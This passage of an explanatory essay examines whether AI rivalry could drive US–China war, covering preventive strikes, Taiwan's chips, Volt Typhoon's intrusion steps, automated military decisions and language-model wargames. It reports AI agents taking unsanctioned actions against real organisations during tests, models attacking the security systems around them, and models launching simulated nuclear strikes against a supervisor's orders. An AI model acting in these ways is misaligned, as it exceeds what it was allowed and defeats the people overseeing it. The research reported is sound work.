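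The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.8 over six years, in steps of 0.05 a year, each step is small enough for the rising state to compensate the declining state, which therefore never fights. The declining state ends up just as weak as in the first example, but no single year is its last good chance to fight. This may partly explain why the United States could overtake Britain over several decades without a war.

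Real leaders do not know their chances exactly, and they may not weigh them calmly. In DiCicco and colleagues' discussion of his book, Chan draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory suggesting that people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A government that felt it was losing its position might fight even at a cost above 4. Japan's leaders took this kind of gamble in 1941.

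### Attacking a rival's AI programme

In AI, China and the United States could swap the roles they have in the Thucydides trap, where China is the rising power and the United States is the fearful one. The United States is ahead, and if its companies automated AI research and pulled away quickly, China would face a sudden loss of power. In the example, China would be the declining state, with one year left to act.

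Nuclear weapons would normally stop it. No prize in the example is worth more than 10, and either country would lose far more than that in a nuclear war. But China would have options between accepting American dominance and starting a nuclear war. It could sabotage or bomb data centres and hope that the United States would hold back. Suppose that China would lose 100 on the same scale in a nuclear war. If it thought that a limited attack had a 3 per cent chance of leading to one, the expected loss would be 3 and it would attack. At 5 per cent the expected loss would be 5 and it would not, but no intelligence agency can tell those two risks apart.

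The example also exaggerates what an attack could achieve. It assumes that one war settles the matter permanently, while a strike on data centres would probably only delay a programme. As Rendall and colleagues point out, eliminating a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power much between states with well-protected nuclear weapons. In the terms of the example, he would expect a rise to 0.55 or less, not 0.8.

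No country has yet bombed the laboratories of a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from acquiring a new technology. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China could not yet have hit back with a nuclear weapon. Data centres are now targets in war, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already fighting, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain had a nuclear deterrent.

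Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper that examines three ways AGI could lead to preventive war. They find that the probability is low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

That seems surprising, because the state without AGI has more to fear, but the worked example suggests one explanation. Suppose a state with a monopoly has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, and this will fall to 0.5 next year when its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 8 − c, and at high costs waiting is worth at most 1, so the state will fight if the war costs it less than 7. The state that expected to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would fight only at a cost below 4. Both lose the same 0.3, but the stronger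 state is more likely to win, so it can accept a higher cost. It might also hope that AGI would reduce the cost by helping to protect it from retaliation.

The best-known monopoly on a decisive weapon, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, ended without a preventive war. Some Americans called for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb, but no president seriously pursued the idea. American leaders also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, so they may never have felt that their last chance to attack was approaching. A government watching a rival's AI improve every month would have more warning, which could increase the temptation to attack while it still had the advantage.

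Whether an AI race leads to war depends heavily on what leaders believe. A later RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out the factors that might push a state towards an attack. The newsletter Import AI inferred from it that if an attack is more likely when leaders believe AI will transform the balance of power, experts who explain the technology to them could make war more likely. Import AI concedes that keeping leaders uninformed sounds crazy, but says the case for informing them isn't airtight. Rendall and colleagues point out that complacent leaders may also underestimate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Ignorance is a poor safeguard in any case, because it would end in the middle of a crisis, as soon as a rival's progress became impossible to ignore.

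In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make the more practical proposal that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. If this worked, a Chinese breakthrough would harm the United States less, and it would have less reason to attack. A rise to 0.8 would become a rise to something closer to 0.55. But this would not reduce China's fear of an American breakthrough, and China would have to take similar steps. If resilience made the United States bolder, it might even increase that fear.

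### Taiwan

The United States and China could fight in Taiwan over AI, even if a direct attack on either country's data centres is unlikely. Beijing regards the island as part of China. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately does not say whether it would defend the island. Taiwan's factories make the chips that American companies use to train their best models.

China could slow American AI without attacking American territory by blockading Taiwan. A blockade would stop the supply of new chips, and Beijing could present it as a domestic matter rather than an attack on a rival's technology. Chinese leaders might think it less likely to lead to nuclear war than bombing a data centre in Texas. They could easily be wrong, because the United States might try to break the blockade, and the two navies would then face each other at close range over something both governments consider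 vital.

A blockade would also be a poor way for China to catch up. It would stop new chips from arriving, but American companies would keep the ones they had, which already give them far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Keeping the gap from widening might appeal to a Chinese government that expected it to widen without limit, but not if the computers already running were enough to automate AI research.

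Chips affect how much each side would lose from a war. As long as Chinese companies depend on chips from Taiwan, a war that destroyed the factories would hurt China too. American export controls weaken this reason to avoid war, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less when nobody can make them. Beijing's push for Chinese companies to use domestic processors also weakens it. The United States is trying to bring more chip production home. If it succeeds, it will have less reason to fight for Taiwan, and China will lose one way to put pressure on American AI. A Chinese leader who wanted to use that pressure would have a reason to do so before that happens.

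Rendall and colleagues make the more modest claim that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. This is easier to defend than the idea that China would invade for the chips. Beijing claimed the island for decades before anyone made advanced chips there, and an agreement on AI would leave that claim in place. But the race gives both governments another reason not to back down. Either could decide to fight over Taiwan because it believed that whoever controlled the island's factories would be stronger in ten years, even if it did not believe in superintelligence.

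## Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks would escalate

China could use cyberattacks to hurt the United States in a crisis without blockading Taiwan or bombing a data centre. American security agencies believe that Chinese hackers have spent years preparing to disrupt power, water and communications in the United States. Cyberattacks between rivals have rarely escalated, and researchers have plausible explanations for this. But those explanations are based on operations that people planned and ran, so they may not hold now that AI can do much of that work.

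### Hidden access that looks like preparation for war

The Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, investigated it with the FBI and the National Security Agency. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the group broke into organisations that run communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on the Pacific island of Guam. In some networks it had kept its access for at least five years. A typical break-in went like this:

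1. The hackers studied the target's network, security and staff.
2. They got in through a flaw in a device that faces the internet, such as a router or firewall.
3. They stole an administrator's password and used it to move around the network.
4. They copied the database that holds everyone's login details and probably cracked the passwords on their own computers.
5. They looked for a route from the office network to the machines that control equipment such as pumps and power supplies.

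After that, the intruders did almost nothing except return over several years to steal the latest passwords. They rarely installed malicious software and mostly used tools already on the network, which left security programs little to find. In one case they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services later. Volt Typhoon mostly took passwords rather than the documents a spy would want, and a small water company has few secrets worth years of work. CISA (2025) warned that other Chinese hackers, whose activity overlaps with a group called Salt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure around the world for espionage. Both groups wanted to stay in networks unnoticed for a long time, so an engineer who had just discovered an intruder could not immediately tell whether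 it was there to spy or to prepare for disruption.

Hackers usually have to gain access long before they attack, and they can use the same access for spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines how this ambiguity could escalate a crisis between the United States and China. For example, American engineers might find Chinese hackers in the network that controls power to a Pacific naval base while Chinese ships were gathering off Taiwan. The president might order a strike before the base lost power, even if the hackers had been there for years and had no orders to act.

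When the agencies found Volt Typhoon, they published warnings and advice on removing it, and the US government disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide. The lack of a military response is encouraging, but the discovery did not come during a military crisis.

### Nuclear command, false blame and AI agents

An intrusion into nuclear command and control would be more dangerous. This system includes the sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Parts of it also serve conventional forces, so a hacker who broke into a satellite network to disrupt an enemy's ships might unintentionally disrupt its missile warnings. The enemy could then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. In *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan generally doubt that cyber operations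 lead to war, but they make an exception for threats to nuclear command.

A government might also blame the wrong country. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that it is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to retaliate. Investigators often recognise hackers by their software and working habits. AI may remove some of these clues, because hackers anywhere can download the same open-weight model and have it write their tools. A third country that wanted the two powers to fight could take advantage of this.

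Doubt about who was responsible for a cyberattack should discourage retaliation, but politics can make leaders more certain than the evidence justifies. In a survey experiment, Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that Americans were more willing to retaliate when both political parties agreed on who was behind an attack. If the parties agreed on the wrong country, that could increase support for retaliating against it.

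Some attacks might happen without a human ordering them. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered outside systems without authorisation while developers were training or testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that, during one of its routine cyber tests, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". If a Chinese ministry had been among the victims, Beijing could have traced the intrusion to a British government agency.

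A government might struggle to tell such an accident from an attack, because the break-in itself could look the same. Volt Typhoon's patience and choice of targets showed that its intrusions were deliberate, and an agent trying to pass a test would probably be easier to detect and go after targets of no military value. But an agent that escaped from a military laboratory might have practised on power grids. The best evidence would be the developer's records of the agent's instructions, but the rival would control those records and, if it had ordered the attack, could forge them to make it look like an accident.

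Through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, each government can report only the accidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The victim is also much more likely to believe a warning that arrives before it has found the intruder than an excuse that arrives afterwards.

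### What AI can now do

AISI tests models on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network on which Kimi K3 later finished one attack out of ten. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment Volt Typhoon was trying to reach.

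AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The estimates are rough because AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

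As in the Kimi K3 test, nobody defended these networks. The models also started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working break-ins without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

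The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, found clearer limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest category and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold also concerns hardened systems, so the two companies seem to define "hardened" differently. Astra avoided detection only about half the time, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An operation like Volt Typhoon, in which hackers stay hidden for years, would need to avoid detection much more reliably.

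The evidence on whether Astra would attack without orders is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But later in September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

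### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), asked why cyber escalation had not yet happened if cyberspace was so dangerous. (Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan.) They gave four reasons:

- A government that wants to retaliate may not have a cyberattack ready, because it has to find a flaw and gain access first.
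- Even if it has one, the effects are uncertain and often limited.
- Using it has a price, since the victim may close the hole and the attacker may lose a source of intelligence.
- Military retaliation is unlikely, because cyberattacks seldom do enough damage to provoke it.

In their later book, the Lonergans add that secrecy can calm a crisis, because a government that has not publicly acknowledged an attack on it is under less pressure to respond and has time to think.

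The historical record mostly supports them. *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of the book, combines several collections of cyber incidents to follow pairs of rival states over many years, with special attention to the cases where escalation was most likely. The Lonergans find that it was rare even in those cases. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness reached a similar conclusion in their own 2018 study of rival states. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan 2022) points out that cyberattacks also played a negligible part in the early fighting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

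In one experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider told members of the American public about attacks on the United States that did comparable damage by different means. They were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack. In another experiment, Lauren Sukin asked Americans which strikes their own side should use. They preferred cyberattacks to strikes with any other type of weapon, even when the expected casualties and effectiveness were the same. If people do not think of a cyberattack as an act of war, leaders have more room to hold back from retaliating, but they may also be more willing to launch one.

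The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) reports simulations and surveys in which Jensen and Valeriano gave people a wide range of options for responding to a military crisis. Those who chose cyber operations mostly did so to calm the crisis. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described a separate survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred more aggressive options. These results are less reassuring than they are usually taken to be, because if national leaders resembled the respondents, almost one in five would choose the more aggressive options, and one such leader could be enough to start a war.

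The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, objects that this research was not designed to show what cyber operations do during a military crisis. According to a separate essay for the Atlantic Council, cyber operations are fairly safe in day-to-day competition, but there is no evidence that this holds in a crisis. Healey and Jervis suggest an explanation in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020): cyber weapons let leaders hit back without killing anyone in quiet times, but could encourage a surprise attack when war is close. If they are right, we can learn little from decades of peacetime hacking about how the United States and China would behave in a crisis over Taiwan.

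### A wargame about nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame of a severe crisis, played by 580 people in 115 teams. Most of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years' professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

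The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyberattack that could stop the enemy launching its nuclear weapons, one faced an enemy with such an attack, one was in both positions, and one was in neither. None of the teams in the second group used their nuclear weapons early, although many experts would have expected teams that feared losing control of those weapons to do so.

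| Who had a cyberattack on nuclear command | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

Players whose own systems were vulnerable often said this made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their weapons would work. Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyberattack, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent comes from about three teams, so it could easily be due to chance.

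Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence was the main danger. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to knock out the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on nuclear command. Teams that had the cyberattack had good reason to include it, since their briefing said it would probably work. The better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyberattack included it in their plans anyway.

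Fear was dangerous in a less direct way. Some teams that could not trust their communications authorized lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system, so an intruder who wanted to spy on that system could have started a nuclear war.

The game had no live opponent, and the cyberattack was probably much more powerful than a real one would be. Players knew that nobody would die, although many still treated nuclear weapons as unthinkable. One player, who was acting as head of state and pushed to use them, reported being impeached by the rest of the team.

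### Whether the findings apply to AI

AI weakens some of the reasons for restraint more than others. If a model can find a flaw and write code to exploit it within hours, an angry government is more likely to have a cyberattack ready. If that government can easily get back in by another route, it loses less by using its current access in an attack. AI does less to make the effects predictable, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the target's software but not on the real power grid, with its unusual wiring and experienced operators.

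AI could also increase the damage. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". Kreps and Das found that Americans were much more willing to support air strikes when a cyberattack had killed people. An attack that disabled hundreds of hospitals at once would kill many more people than any cyberattack so far, and the public might no longer see it as less serious than a bombing.

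Secrecy can calm a crisis only if leaders have time to investigate before they respond. Human hackers may take weeks to move through a network, which gives defenders time to work out what the hackers want. An AI agent might move through the same network in an afternoon. Governments would then be tempted to let software respond automatically, before anyone had established who was responsible.

The past record also cannot rule out a small risk of war. If 300 cyber operations passed without a war, the risk from each could still be as high as 1 per cent. Even a tiny risk matters if AI makes operations much more common. If one operation in 10,000 leads to war, the chance of war is about 1 per cent a year with 100 operations a year, but about 63 per cent with 10,000. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every operation carries the same risk, when many would be trivial and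 governments would get used to them.

Alarm can also push rivals toward cooperation. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that worry about Mythos in both capitals had prompted discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but fixing a flaw stops everyone who might have used it. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, so much depends on how quickly defenders fix them. Volt Typhoon often used flaws that were already public, and it hid behind old routers that their makers no longer updated. Some of its victims were small organisations with little security. A better tool for finding flaws would have helped them only if somebody had also installed the fixes.

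For now, AI probably helps attackers most against weak targets. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Water companies and hospitals are therefore at greater risk than nuclear forces, if those forces are as well protected as they should be.

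Defenders may get advanced AI hacking abilities before attackers do. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people working on defence. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though they may take longer to match an advance as large as Mythos. Defenders may be able to repair a web browser in a few months, but they cannot replace the old equipment in a power grid that quickly.

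Better defence could make a crisis more dangerous. Schneider and colleagues cite the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, who argue that an attacker may feel pressure to use its access to a network before losing it. If American engineers used AI to hunt for intruders in the power grid during a Taiwan crisis, Chinese commanders might expect to lose access that had taken years to build, and decide to use it first. Removing the intruders when there is no crisis would be much safer. Schneider and colleagues also recommend more backup routes and fewer central hubs in nuclear communications, so that no attacker could be confident of disabling them.

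## Whether automated military decisions would hasten war

A missile can hit a warship before the crew can discuss a response, so many navies have defensive guns that can fire without an order. Competition could lead armed forces to automate larger decisions too, such as whether to put nuclear forces on alert. Two governments might then go to war because software, or people hurrying to keep up with it, had acted on a mistake.

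### Why each side would delegate

Suppose American and Chinese ships confront each other near Taiwan, each within range of missiles that take two minutes to arrive. An American officer who needs one minute to check a computer's recommendation uses half that time. If Chinese ships fire without such a check, American commanders will want to drop theirs, and Chinese commanders who expect this have a reason to drop theirs first. Both navies would be safer if both kept the check, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Neither can see what the other has done, because the difference may be a single software setting.

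The Pentagon is already trying to speed up its decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its strategy for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the armed services, in which AI would analyse incoming data "with increasing speed and autonomy". One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and control. People would still be in charge of nuclear weapons, but they could come to rely on the same fast machine analysis as the rest of the military. Implementation probably lags behind the plan, since congressional auditors recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring its progress.

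Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state has good reason to fear that a first strike would kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Automation might also help it bargain. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne (2026) cites in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it relies on an automated system, because people have less chance to back down. They would also have less chance to stop the system after a false alarm.

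In a crisis, errors and haste could enter at each stage of a decision:

1. Warning: software sorts data from satellites, radars and intercepted messages. It may mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, and an enemy may deliberately mislead it.
2. Recommendation: a program ranks the possible responses. It may leave out the option of waiting or of calling the other government.
3. Approval: an officer or a president decides, perhaps within minutes and without seeing the original data. If the software has been right for years, they will probably agree with it.
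4. Response: forces go on alert or open fire. The rival's sensors detect this, and the rival's software issues a warning of its own.

A human decision at the third stage is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and some independent information. Soldiers were supervising the American Patriot air-defence batteries that mistook a British jet and an American jet for incoming missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and shot both down, killing three airmen.

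### The 1983 false alarm and the "dead hand"

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

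Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Still, he was right to weigh the warning against how unlikely an attack was. Suppose a system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of alarms will be real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, about half of them will be. The same false alarm is therefore much harder to dismiss in a crisis, when acting on it would be most dangerous. AI would not remove this problem, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from.

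The Soviet Union later built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military high command, authority to retaliate passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it.

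Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but it is at most a partial one, because people switched the system on and other people made the final decision. It may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real. His argument depends on the system responding to explosions that had already happened. Software that recommended a launch because it predicted an attack would have the opposite effect, since leaders would have to act before they could know whether the prediction was right.

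### Language models in simulated crises

In 2023 the Pentagon tested five large language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Researchers outside government have since put such models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early experiment with five models. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The games began in peacetime, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack, and each model played ten from each starting point.

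All the models escalated early on, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation during the games. All of them built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. They differed much more in their use of nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never used them. In the games that began in peace, nations run by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, which was 0.21 per cent of their actions.

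GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20. It justified one attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The result suggests that the other models' restraint depends heavily on their training, though no sensible government would deploy a model without it.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) studied what makes a model favour military intervention. He gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 640 short descriptions of a possible intervention and asked it to score each from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). He submitted each description 100 times. The descriptions combined five scenarios with seven factors, such as the chance of victory, each set to high or low.

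The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a good chance of victory raised it by 23. Heavy civilian casualties lowered it by only 6. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for preventive war, raised it by just 1 point.

Chupilkin tested five other models on a scenario that resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity raised Claude's score by 19 points. Oddly, a better chance of victory lowered it by almost 8, so Claude may have misunderstood the scenario. A defence ministry that changed its AI supplier could get quite different advice about the same war.

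Two of Chupilkin's scenarios resemble a war over Taiwan. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 43 for defending a self-governing island and 30 for invading one. This difference is hard to interpret because every scenario ended with the question of whether to invade "Country B", even when Country B was the island to be defended.

#### Nuclear crises between frontier models

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each side chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without first seeing the other's choice.

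Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
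| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may overstate actual use, because Payne's scale ranked a threat of strategic attack above a tactical strike, so a side that only made the threat would also count. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game randomly made some nuclear actions more extreme to represent accidents.

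Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. If the deadline explains most of it, a model that looked cautious in tests without time pressure could become aggressive in a real crisis.

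No model made a concession, although eight of the options would have allowed it. The rules help explain this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Some scenarios also included a message to a leader that "this opportunity may not come again". The results are therefore good evidence that the models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that rewards escalation, but much weaker evidence that they would recommend using them in a real crisis.

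#### A larger test with different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models on several areas of nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

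Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference. One reason for it is that Jensen and colleagues asked for single decisions, whereas Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and required about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent, which is still only half of Payne's figure. His rules, and an opponent that hit back, probably explain much of the rest.

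The models also gave inconsistent answers. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing the order of the options each time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw only one of these answers would not know that the model might give the opposite one if asked again.

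The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). The difference is not necessarily a bias, because nuclear states have different doctrines. The study did not put its questions to human experts, who might have been inconsistent too.

### Prompts, stakes and human control

A small change to a model's instructions can greatly change the results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful version of the game designed by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random reduced the score by 48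 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that the alarming behaviour can be changed. But a government could just as easily tell a model to be bold, and a less random model can make the same mistakes more consistently. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so a government that wanted to win a confrontation might remove the calming instruction. Instructions can also fail. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models carried out simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

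Nobody dies in these simulations, so wargames with human players are a fairer comparison than real crises. Jensen and colleagues cite a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options.

Most of the experiments also give the model a role that few governments say they would allow. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China did so together in 2024. A model is more likely to advise than to decide, but it could still influence the outcome by including a nuclear threat among the options a leader sees. Rivera and colleagues warn that people overloaded with information may approve recommendations with little thought,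 which would leave the decision effectively to the software. None of these experiments had a person review the model's choices before they took effect, so they cannot show how often someone would have stopped it.

### Whether AI could give leaders more time

People also make bad decisions under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer system showed it climbing. Software that drew their attention to the contradiction might have prevented the attack. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI could be less prone than people to emotion and misperception, and could therefore make some wars less likely.

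Payne's games offer mixed support for this. In one, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a similar spiral but then escalated sharply. In a third, Gemini made a very human mistake by expecting GPT-5.2 to stick to conventional weapons because it had held back before. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign on that same turn. In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, Payne argued that an AI that assumed everyone was rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

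AI could also give leaders more time to decide. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. If software could analyse a warning in one minute instead of ten, the president would have nine more minutes to think. It could also check automatically whether radar confirmed what the satellites had reported, which Petrov wanted to know in 1983. But the president would gain those minutes only if commanders did not use them to act sooner. The simulations do not test this, because none gave a human leader an AI adviser and measured how quickly or how well that person decided.

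A government whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike could forbid anyone to act on a machine's warning until people had checked it. If Fearon is right that the great powers can keep their deterrents safe, they can safely adopt such a rule. The captain of a ship near Taiwan cannot safely wait for such a check, because the delay might mean losing the ship. AI is therefore more likely to give people extra time for decisions about nuclear weapons than for decisions in the conventional fighting that would probably come first. Some hope that brain-machine interfaces could help people keep up with the machines in that fighting.

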